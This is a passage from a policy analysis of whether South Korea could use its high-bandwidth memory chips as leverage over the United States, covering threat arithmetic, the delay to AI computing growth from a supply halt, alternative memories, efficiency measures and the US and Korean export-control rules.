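With two months' stock, the leading power loses nothing for two months and then 10 a month for four months, while the middle power loses sales from the first day. Even 1.2 months of stock, about five weeks, would remove the middle power's advantage. In the fourth row, new suppliers and redesigned products reduce the leading power's monthly loss from 10 to 9, then 8, and so on.

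The middle power benefits from a long cut-off if the leading power has stockpiles, but from a short one if it has substitutes. If the leading power has two months' stock and no substitutes, the two sides' total losses become equal only after ten months. If it has substitutes but no stock, the middle power's total loss is smaller for the first four months, equal in the fifth and larger from the sixth. If it has both, the middle power's total loss is always larger, because the leading power's stops rising at 36 however long the dispute lasts.

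This is why market share is a poor guide to leverage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity as relevant factors. New HBM factories take years to build, so new capacity would arrive much more slowly than in the example. In the early months, buyers' existing stocks could determine how much leverage a supplier has.

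### What the test leaves out

The arithmetic leaves out the retaliating side's own losses from retaliation, which are rarely zero. If the harsher retaliation in the first case added 3 a month to the leading power's losses, its total loss would rise from 60 to 78, compared with 84 for the middle power. This omission matters particularly for memory, because the United States would prolong its own shortage if it cut off the equipment and spare parts that Samsung and SK hynix need.

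Comparing the two losses also leaves out what the dispute is about. Under the participation constraint, the leading power weighs its own loss from the threat against what it would lose by giving in, and the middle power's loss does not directly affect that decision. A threat that would lose the middle power 84 if carried out could still win a concession worth 5, if the leading power believed it. Rogers's second condition is therefore too strict as a general rule, but it is a reasonable guide to credibility, because governments are less likely to carry out threats that hurt them more than their opponents.

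Belief can go into the sum as well. A leading power that expects to lose 60 from a cut-off, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the cut-off will happen, should give in if 60 × *p* is more than the concession costs:

- A concession costing 5 needs a probability above about 8%.
- A concession costing 30 needs a probability above 50%.
- A concession costing more than 60 is out of reach even if the threat is certain.

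A bluff might win something small, then, but a large demand needs a threat that the other side takes very seriously.

Clayton and colleagues note that a hegemon can gain by carrying out a threat at a loss, because other countries see it and comply next time. A middle power that might use its memory chips as leverage once in a generation has much less to gain from this, and it also has a reputation as a reliable supplier to protect. In Clayton and colleagues' model, countries that expect such threats start producing more of the input at home, while offers of a benefit have a weaker effect. Even talking about leverage can therefore reduce it. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), advises governments that control a chokepoint to preserve it within allied coalitions and use it as a deterrent, not as a routine weapon.

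Finally, the test treats each country as a single actor. In South Korea the losses would fall first on Samsung, SK hynix and their shareholders, while the benefit, such as better access to AI models, would go largely to other people, so the companies would have strong reason to resist. The United States could also press the companies directly to act against their government's wishes, as hegemons often do with foreign firms.

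### Raising the price or cutting supply

In practice, an export ban works quite differently from a higher price, although in the economic model it is an infinitely high export tax.

HBM's large share of component costs counts against Akimitsu's claim that the danger lies in losing an upstream input, not in its price. How much it counts depends on who is paying. Suppose the price of HBM doubles:

- The chip designer's bill for components rises by about 63%.
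- The accelerator's price rises by about 18%, if Nvidia passes on the extra cost and no more. With a gross margin above 70%, all of Nvidia's costs come to less than 30% of its revenue, and HBM is at most about 63% of that.
- The cost of owning and running an AI data centre rises by about 11%. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of that cost.

The last two figures are rough and probably too high, because Nvidia has costs besides components and servers contain more than accelerators. They also apply an average for four chip designers to Nvidia alone. Even so, Akimitsu's claim is clearly wrong for a company that designs accelerators and roughly right for a laboratory that uses them. A laboratory racing its competitors would probably pay 11% more for computing without slowing down much.

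A higher price earns the seller money, while a cut-off loses it, but a high price is not leverage by itself. A threat has to give the target a way to avoid the harm, and Samsung and SK hynix charge American customers a high price whatever the US government does. SK hynix's 80% operating margin suggests that the companies already capture much of what buyers are willing to pay. To turn price into pressure, the South Korean government would have to do something like tax HBM exports and offer to lift the tax in return for a concession. If the tax were bearable, American buyers might simply pay it, giving South Korea more revenue but no change in American policy.

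Suppliers can also choose which customers to serve first. In a sold-out market, delaying one customer costs the seller very little, because another will buy the stacks. This would cut the middle power's own loss in the earlier example from 6 a month towards zero. But four American chip designers use nearly all of the world's HBM, so moving a delivery from Nvidia to Google hurts Nvidia and leaves the United States as a whole no worse off. Nvidia might then lobby Washington on the supplier's behalf, though.

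### Access, rules or a halt

Because a threat can win only limited concessions, it matters what a middle power asks for. Access to advanced AI is the easiest demand to grant, and recent events have given middle powers a reason to make it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Middle power AI agency*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the directive as the closing of a chokepoint controlled by the United States.

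American companies earn money by selling access to their models, so the United States would mainly give up the freedom to change its mind if it promised to keep that access open. A middle power could also present its threat as a response, saying that it would cut off memory chips only if it lost access to the models. Sim and colleagues recommend using leverage for this kind of deterrence, which would require the United States only to leave existing arrangements alone.

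A say over the rules is a bigger demand. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers first insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. As a back-up, they would use their leverage to ensure that any future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Such an agreement would restrict what may be the most powerful technology either country has, and it would have to hold indefinitely, whereas leverage from a memory shortage might last a few years. Once new factories opened, the United States could break the agreement with few consequences, unless the middle powers had a lasting way to check and enforce it.

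Some rules that middle powers want would also benefit the United States, which makes them easier to get. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a hegemon can lead others to an arrangement that benefits everyone, while choosing the version closest to its own wishes. Middle powers that control a scarce input might be able to shift that choice somewhat in their favor, even if they could not impose a rule that Washington opposed.

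The United States would lose more by stopping frontier development than by making any other concession, because it would give up a lead it considers vital to its security, possibly while China carried on. In the earlier example's terms, that loss is far greater than 60, so even a fully credible threat to inflict a loss of 60 could not secure the concession. Withholding memory could still slow American development without any agreement, by leaving companies with fewer accelerators. This would be denial, and it would work only while those companies could neither find other memory nor manage with less.

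## If Korean memory stopped, how fast would frontier AI slow, and what could replace it?

If South Korea stopped supplying HBM, AI companies could keep training and serving models on the accelerators they already have, because the memory is built into each accelerator's package and needs no resupply. The halt would reduce the supply of new accelerators. The world's computing power has been more than doubling each year, so a normal year's deliveries add more capacity than all the chips in use at the start of the year.

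### The delay from a one-year halt

Suppose AI computing capacity normally grows by a factor *g* each year, and chip designers can still build a share *s* of the usual new accelerators during the halt. Set the starting capacity at 1. A normal year adds *g* − 1, so after a year of the halt capacity is:

1 + *s*(*g* − 1)

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives growth since 2022 as about 3.3-fold a year. Micron had 21% of HBM revenue in every quarter from mid-2025 to early 2026. If only Micron kept selling, the result would be:

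1 + 0.21 × 2.3 ≈ 1.48

World capacity would end the year at about 1.48 times its starting level instead of 3.3 times. At its usual pace, it would have reached 1.48 times after about four months (log 1.48 / log 3.3 ≈ 0.33 of a year), so the halt would set capacity back by about eight months.

Growth has since slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The formula uses growth in the whole stock rather than in quarterly additions, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the stock's growth at 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, capacity after a year-long halt is 1.34, about half of the 2.6 it would otherwise reach. The delay is still a little over eight months, because slower growth means that the halt removes less capacity but also that the same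 amount of capacity normally takes longer to build.

| Length of halt | Capacity without a halt | Capacity with only Micron | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.06 | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.13 | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 2.60 | 1.34 | 8.4 months |
| 24 months | 6.76 | 2.21 | 14 months |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that Micron's output grows as fast as the whole market would have without the stoppage. If Micron's output stayed at its first-day level, the delay would be nearly 10 months after one year and 20 after two.

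The table also depends on these assumptions:

- Micron's share of revenue matches its share of accelerators. Its 18% in the second quarter of 2026 would make the one-year delay 8.8 months. TrendForce's forecast in bits, which leaves Micron 22% for the year, would make it 8.2.
- Each accelerator carries as much HBM as before.
- TSMC's packaging and all other parts remain available.
- No one else fills the gap. The Chinese memory makers are the obvious candidates, but they are on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military.
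- Old chips keep working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out because rapid growth makes them a small part of the total. In a halt they would matter more, since few new chips would arrive to replace the failures.

Epoch AI's capacity figures also measure rated 8-bit arithmetic, in units of Nvidia's H100, which misses part of what newer chips offer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If growth in agent capacity depended on new chips as much as growth in arithmetic did, a year's halt would leave agent capacity at 1.76 times its starting level instead of 4.6 times. The delay would be slightly shorter than for arithmetic, at about seven and a half months, but the shortfall at the end of the year would be larger.

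The delay could be made up later only if the Korean factories kept running. Samsung and SK hynix could then store the memory stacks and release them when the dispute ended, and accelerator production would catch up as fast as TSMC could do the packaging. If the factories stopped, the output from that period would be permanently lost.

A delay in computing capacity need not delay AI progress by the same amount. Researchers can improve algorithms on the chips they already have, and a laboratory determined to protect its next model can move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. OpenAI could therefore have increased its research computing by about 50% by giving up half of its service to customers, though it would have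 lost a great deal of revenue.

### Stocks, and who gets the remaining chips

Chips take time to install after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, which corresponds to a lag of one or two quarters between sale and use. Running capacity would therefore grow as usual for the first three to six months of a halt, while data centres installed chips they had already bought. After a year, it would be about six and a half months behind schedule with a one-quarter lag, or four and a half with a two-quarter lag. The rest of the delay would appear later, unless the halt had ended and suppliers had made up the missed deliveries.

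How soon a memory cutoff would slow frontier AI depends partly on whether buyers have the electricity and buildings to use the chips they already own. Tunguz reports in *What if we run out of capacity* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. A buyer in that position would hardly notice a short interruption in supply.

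Stocks further up the chain would help less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that Nvidia's unfinished inventory includes processors that have been fabricated but have not yet received any memory, and these would pile up unused. The useful stock is the loose HBM held by Nvidia, TSMC and other buyers, but no one publishes how much there is. American buyers would find it harder to stockpile HBM in a sold-out market than Chinese companies did in late 2024.

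The leading laboratories could also get more than their usual share of the remaining supply. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI) used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025. If the equivalent of 16 million were running worldwide, these five used 38% of the total.

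Take those figures as the starting point for a one-year halt:

- In a normal year, growth of 2.6-fold would add 25.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide and bring the five developers to about 16 million.
- With only Micron's memory, the world would add 5.4 million.
- If the five developers got all of them, they would have 11.5 million, or 1.9 times what they started with.

Their delay would be about four months, half the world average. To avoid any delay, they would need another 4.4 million, nearly half of what other users had at the start.

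This is an extreme case, because Micron's customers have contracts and would not all give up their supply. But computing power does move towards whoever pays most. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Large AI buyers already get priority for HBM, as CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes, while smaller companies, universities and governments are less able to pay.

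The four-month figure has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the five developers would otherwise have grown at the same rate as everyone else, but OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If all five would have grown fourfold a year, the same 11.5 million would put them six and a half months behind. Second, the developers have less and less room to take chips from others. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's total capacity.

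If a middle power halted supply to put pressure on the frontier laboratories, it would first hurt everyone those laboratories can outbid, including AI companies and public research centres in other middle powers.

### Micron's expansion

Micron would have to make nearly five times as much HBM to replace both Korean suppliers, and it had no spare output. By December 2025 it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, according to Newsquawk's *Micron Technology Inc (MU) CEO says Co. has completed agreements on price* (2025). The news aggregator Particle News reports in *Micron Bets $200 Billion on U.S. Fabs* that Micron could fill only half to two thirds of some customers' orders.

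Micron's quickest option would be to switch ordinary DRAM production to HBM. HBM takes about 22% of the wafers that the three big makers use for DRAM. If we assume for illustration that Micron runs about a fifth of those wafers, it could in principle match nearly all of today's HBM wafer use by making no other DRAM. In practice, it would run out of equipment for making TSVs, thinning wafers and stacking dies long before that. It would also leave makers of phones, cars and servers without memory just as Korean supplies stopped. Even a partial switch would take more than six months to produce finished stacks.

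Stacking capacity is growing, but outside the United States. Micron's $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore was due to open in 2026 and add significant capacity from 2027, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Micron breaks ground on $7 billion HBM facility in Singapore*. Micron is also spending $9.6 billion on a plant in Hiroshima, Particle News reports, and has agreed to buy a $1.8 billion site at Tongluo in Taiwan, according to Rallies' *Micron Accelerates 1-Gamma DRAM Ramp and HBM4 Shipments, Acquires $1.8B Tongluo Site*. These projects make buyers less dependent on South Korea but further concentrate memory production in East Asia.

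### New plants in the United States

Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, and CSIS expects new plants to raise this to 10% over the next decade. Micron's first new factory in Boise, Idaho, will be the earliest large addition. In mid-2025 the company expected its first wafers in the second half of 2027. TrendForce reported in 2026 that Micron had moved the date earlier, and the trade publication I-Connect007 puts it in mid-2027.

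| Plant | What it will produce | Status and expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Boise, first factory | DRAM wafers | Under construction; first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Boise, second factory | DRAM wafers | Ground preparation; operating by 2028 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM wafers | Work began in January 2026; operating by 2030 |
| Micron, Manassas, Virginia | Long-lived older memory now, HBM packaging later | Packaging to follow once Idaho makes enough DRAM |
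| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging only | Production planned for the second half of 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Logic chips | No memory in the original plans |

After the first Idaho wafers are made, customers must test and approve the new factory's chips, and the dies must be stacked to make HBM. Idaho dies are therefore very unlikely to appear in HBM before 2028, and at first Micron would have to stack them in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details new U.S. fab projects* expects that by the time Micron packages HBM in Virginia, the product will be HBM5 or HBM6, one or two generations after today's.

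The US government has awarded SK hynix more than $450 million for its Indiana plant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chipmaking, but the plant will only stack and package dies. SK hynix makes its HBM dies in South Korea, so a Korean ban that covered dies as well as finished stacks would leave the plant with nothing to package. The company may invest more in the United States. *SK Hynix reportedly held U.S. talks on HBM supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that it met privately with a senior State Department official in June and that the two sides may have discussed doing so. A factory for DRAM wafers would matter much more than another packaging line.

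American plants would therefore do almost nothing to offset a halt in 2027 and only a little to offset one in 2028. The largest expansion is in South Korea, where, according to CSIS, Samsung and SK hynix each plan two new plants at a cost of more than $500 billion. If those plans go ahead, American buyers could have more domestic memory in the early 2030s and still depend on South Korea for most of their HBM.

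### Other kinds of memory

A buyer without HBM cannot simply use another type of memory in an existing accelerator, because the circuits at the edge of the processor are built for HBM. Unless a suitable processor is already on sale, chip designers would need to develop one, which normally takes years.

Four types of memory are possible alternatives to HBM. GDDR is the memory on graphics cards. LPDDR is the low-power DRAM used in phones and some servers. SRAM is very fast memory on the processor die. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a new kind of stack, built like HBM but with flash storage chips in place of DRAM.

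The comparison below uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The last two columns show how many units are needed to hold the weights and the minimum time those units would take to read them all once, if the work were spread perfectly.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Units for 500 GB | Time to read 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
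| HBM3E | Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2 | 31 ms |
| GDDR7 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 6 | 46 ms |
| LPDDR5X | Nvidia Vera, a server processor | 1,500 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 1 | 417 ms |
| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 12 | 0.002 ms |
| HBF | One stack, as Sandisk plans it | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 | 313 ms |

This comparison overstates GDDR's usefulness, because the six cards have to exchange data at every step over standard connectors that carry about 128 GB/s, compared with 1,800 GB/s for the links between Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Graphics cards therefore suit models small enough to fit on one or a few of them. They could also take over prefill, which makes little use of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 for 500 users, who each send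 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Prefill takes about half a second of arithmetic but only about a thousandth of a second of memory traffic, while writing the answers takes 1.1 seconds of memory traffic. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a chip designed for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM.

LPDDR offers plenty of capacity at low power, but it is slow. Each pass takes 417 milliseconds, so a single user of a model that reads all its weights would get little more than two tokens a second. LPDDR suits work that no one is waiting for, such as processing documents overnight, and can store data that does not fit in the HBM.

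SRAM has the opposite problem, because it is fast but holds little data. A rack of Cerebras processors can write text far faster than any GPU, but each processor takes up an entire TSMC wafer and holds 44 GB. Twelve of them would hold Kimi K2.6's weights, with 28 GB left for all its users' caches. SRAM's advantage in a halt is that it needs no memory maker. TSMC makes it as part of the processor, on leading-edge wafers, and AI chips used only a small share of those wafers in 2024 and 2025. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which also builds SRAM-based chips.

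HBF would hold a whole large model in one stack. Ma and Patterson list it among the most promising directions for inference hardware, with about ten times the capacity of HBM. But flash takes much longer than DRAM to begin a read, and it wears out after a limited number of writes. It therefore suits weights, which rarely change, but not training or caches, which change with every token. Sandisk, which is developing HBF with the Korean company SK hynix, aimed to have the first samples ready in the second half of 2026, so HBF could not replace much HBM within a year or two.

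GDDR and LPDDR also come mostly from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which control 95% of the world's memory supply, according to CSIS. How well these chips could replace HBM therefore depends on which memory South Korea stopped supplying. If it stopped only HBM, Samsung and SK hynix could keep selling GDDR and LPDDR, and American designers could fall back on them. If it stopped all memory, GDDR and LPDDR would become scarce too, but the damage would spread to other industries, including in countries whose support South Korea would need.

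### Managing with less memory

AI companies can also make each gigabyte go further. The simplest way is to store the weights with fewer bits. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights would need:

- 2,000 GB at 16 bits, which fills seven B300s
- 1,000 GB at 8 bits, which takes four
- 500 GB at 4 bits, which takes two

Each halving also halves the time needed to read the weights.

Reducing a model's numerical precision to about 4 bits lowers its quality only slightly. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic et al., 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models. Storing and calculating with 8-bit floating-point numbers did not reduce accuracy. Using 8-bit whole numbers reduced it by 1 to 3%, and 4-bit weights did about as well as 8-bit whole numbers. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu et al., 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, where small errors might build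 up. It found that 4-bit weights could match the originals, but that going lower carried a serious risk of losing accuracy. Both studies used open models much smaller than frontier models, whose losses could differ.

How much this would help in a halt depends on how many bits the leading companies already use, which they mostly don't disclose. A company that still served its models at 8 bits could nearly double the number of copies it runs on the same chips by moving to 4. A company already using 4 bits, as Kimi K2.6's developer does, would gain little.

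The key-value cache can shrink as well. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs what it needs from that. According to Epoch AI, this roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention (the step in which the model processes earlier text) but greatly reduces memory traffic. This is usually worthwhile because arithmetic units sit idle during decode. The compressed cache takes about 280 MB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 GB for one of 128,000. Two B300s have 76 GB left after storing the 4-bit weights, which is enough for about 270 users with short prompts but only 16 with the long prompts that AI agents need for large software projects. Developers have to build this kind of attention into a model during training, so it would help the next generation of models more than those already in service.

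Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, save arithmetic but not memory capacity. They also save little memory traffic when many users share a system, because the users' tokens together use nearly all the sub-networks. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, the system therefore reads the full 500 GB at every step. For the same amount of arithmetic, a sparse model needs more memory than a dense one, so a long shortage might push developers back towards smaller, denser models.

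Better software would help with chips of any age. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the large model reads its weights once for the whole batch. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but also that most large providers already do it. There may be more to gain from using existing memory bandwidth better. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version, on Nvidia GPUs, it found that the GPUs achieved only about 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, partly because they were waiting for data from one another. Raising that to 40% would increase output from memory-limited work by a third without new chips.

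Chip designers could also put less of Micron's HBM in each new accelerator. Halving the amount would let the same supply equip twice as many accelerators and cut the delay in the first calculation from 8.4 to 5.5 months. This would help with prefill and much of training, but not with decode, because the world's total memory and bandwidth would not change.

### Would savings reduce demand?

So far, AI companies have used the memory they save to do more. Memory-saving methods have spread since 2024, yet HBM's share of component costs rose over the same period, and Nvidia doubled the memory on its leading accelerator between the H200 and the B300. Economists call this the rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

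Demand for AI has certainly grown fast enough for this. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4-fold at a fixed model size. The levels are much less certain than the trends. Epoch estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and supply at 500 million to 20 billion, counting only Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. Some of the growth in demand results from efficiency, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile.

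In normal times, then, better methods are unlikely to end American companies' dependence on Korean memory, because the companies would keep buying all the HBM they can get and do more with it. During a halt, the amount of memory would be fixed, so every saving from the same methods would help make up for chips that had not arrived. Companies would have a strong reason to adopt savings they had put off as too much trouble. Some of these would take only weeks of engineering, far less time than building a new memory factory.

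## Who decides where memory chips may be sold?

Since the end of 2024, Samsung and SK hynix have needed American permission to sell HBM to Chinese companies, even when they make it in South Korea and ship it from there. If South Korea wanted to use memory as leverage, it would therefore be adding its own restrictions to American ones that already cover the same chips.

### How a US rule reaches a Korean chip

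The HBM control comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. If SK hynix wanted to sell HBM3E stacks to a chip designer in Shanghai, it would have to go through these steps:

1. Check whether the product is on the US control list. The December 2024 rule added HBM above a certain performance, under the code 3A090.c.
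2. Check whether US law applies to a product made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), it does if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if major equipment in the factory is itself a product of such technology.
3. Check the destination and the buyer. HBM needs a licence if it is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also needs one if the buyer has its headquarters in such a country, even if it takes delivery elsewhere.
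4. Apply to BIS for the licence. BIS starts from a presumption of refusal if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those countries. It starts from a presumption of approval for other buyers there, such as a Korean company's plant in China.

The FDPR lets the United States restrict sales of chips made abroad, because hardly any chip factory runs without American technology. A machine built in Japan can bring a Korean factory under the rule if the machine derives from American software or designs. In a parallel rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS presumes that the maker of any integrated circuit has used at least one such tool, and the same reasoning applies to memory. An official at South Korea's trade ministry told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry expected the FDPR to apply to Korean HBM for this reason.

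US export rules cover more shipments than they require licences for. Memory stacks that SK hynix sends to TSMC in Taiwan, for example, are covered but need no licence. BIS could extend the licence requirement by adding destinations to the list.

The older de minimis rule applies US controls to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for exports to China. Suppose an HBM stack sells for $500 and contains $25 of such parts. Those parts make up 5% of its value, so the de minimis rule would not cover it. The FDPR still does, because it depends on how SK hynix made the stack rather than on what the stack contains.

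The December 2024 rule removed the de minimis allowance for some chipmaking machines. A foreign machine of the listed types comes under US controls if it contains even one American chip and is bound for China, unless the exporter's country has an exemption.

### The threshold

The control covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (a stack's bandwidth divided by the area it covers) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. According to the December 2024 rule, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

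An HBM3E stack carries up to 1,254 GB/s, so it would fall below the control threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre only if it covered at least 627 square millimetres (1,254 / 2). That is about three quarters the size of one of the B300's two logic dies, and eight stacks have to fit around those dies. With a more realistic footprint of 110 square millimetres, the stack's density is about 11.4 GB/s per square millimetre (1,254 / 110), nearly six times the threshold.

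A licence exception covers slower memory, with a density below 3.3. Applying both limits to Ma and Patterson's bandwidth figures gives the areas below. The HBM4 figure is from the industry standard, and the faster stacks that Nvidia uses would have to be even larger.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Escapes the control at | Can use the exception above |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 GB/s | 154 mm² | 93 mm² |
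| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 231 mm² | 140 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,254 GB/s | 627 mm² | 380 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 1,024 mm² | 621 mm² |

The exception is therefore useful mainly for older memory, and its conditions are strict. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an approved allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship directly to the packaging site. If the packaging firm is from outside the United States and the approved countries, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the memory in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% halts further shipments until the exporter explains it. If the exporter cannot explain the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

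BIS also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM, which helps determine which Chinese factories may receive controlled equipment. DRAM now counts as advanced if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint, or if its memory cells are smaller than a set size. A single SK hynix HBM3 die stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the density limit, but two stacked dies store 0.32 because they share the same footprint.

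### Memory inside a finished accelerator

The HBM control stops applying once a packaging firm joins the memory to a logic chip whose main function is processing. BIS then treats the whole package as an accelerator and controls it based on its computing performance. Memory attached only to a controller chip is still controlled as HBM.

American policy on accelerators therefore affects how much Korean memory reaches China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some accelerators for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Its conditions cap a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount of that product it ships to customers for use in the United States.

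The change allows sales of Nvidia's H200, so a Chinese company can legally obtain, inside an American accelerator, memory that SK hynix could not sell to it separately. The policy is meant partly to weaken Huawei, on the theory that Chinese companies with access to American accelerators will not want inferior domestic ones. Washington therefore has a reason to keep restricting HBM sold separately, which Huawei needs for its own chips.

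Later measures in 2026 were stricter. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are located. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further rule from November. Exporters now need a licence for accelerators bound for any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to roughly 760 or more of Nvidia's H100s. This rule does not cover loose HBM.

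The November rule also requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. The December 2024 rule had exempted loose HBM from the wider country lists that apply to accelerators. Malaysia is a major destination for Korean HBM, so applying such a list to HBM would give Washington a say over a large part of Korean trade that may have no connection with China.

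South Korean companies had no say in any of this but have to adapt. The November rule sharply narrowed a fast track for approving chips designed in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that this affects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging firms.

Foreign objections sometimes influence US export controls. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce January's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The November rule formally repealed most of it but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

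### What South Korean law allows

South Korea has its own licensing system for strategic items, which are goods with military uses. The Korean law firm Yulchon (2026) notes that the system includes criminal penalties. Chambers' legal guide *Sanctions 2025* (2025) explains that the trade ministry lists these items in a public notice and updates it to match international agreements. Amending a notice is quicker than passing a law, but no international agreement would support a licence requirement aimed at the United States.

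The Foreign Trade Act offers a broader power. Under its Article 11, according to Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), who wrote the guide's South Korean chapter, the government may restrict or prohibit exports for reasons that include:

- complying with treaties
- protecting biological resources
- securing stable supplies for national defence
- promoting science and technology

South Korea uses these provisions to ban goods such as whale meat and natural granite outright, which suggests that the law usually deals with matters far removed from a dispute over AI.

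Seoul could probably find a lawful way to restrict HBM sales to the United States, but it would have to stretch these grounds. During a shortage, it could argue that Korean laboratories and companies need more HBM, which would fall under promoting science and technology. A ban openly meant to win concessions from Washington would be harder to justify. Samsung and SK hynix could challenge it in court, citing Article 3 of the Act, which bases trade on the principle of free and fair trade (English text on FAOLEX). World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid export bans and quotas, with exceptions for essential security and critical shortages.

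South Korea has quickly restricted trade with a single country before. It requires "catch-all" licences for goods that are not on the strategic list but could contribute to weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it raised the number of items that need such a licence for Russia from 57 to 1,402, according to the law firm Hwawoo. So the ministry has the administrative capacity to impose such restrictions. But South Korea was then acting alongside the United States, its main ally, which would be the target of a restriction on HBM.

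South Korea also keeps a list of national core technologies, and companies must obtain approval or file a report before transferring them abroad, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. This law covers know-how, so it would not stop a shipment of finished stacks. It could matter more in the long run, because a Korean company would have to transfer know-how to make DRAM wafers in the United States. If the list covered that know-how, Seoul could delay the one kind of American plant that would reduce dependence on Korean factories, without breaking any contract to supply memory.

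### How allies coordinate

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international forum for controls on military and dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on common lists by consensus, and each applies them through its own laws. Russia is a member and can block any addition, which makes Wassenaar a poor tool for controls directed at Russia's partner China. South Korea could not use it against the United States, which is also a member.

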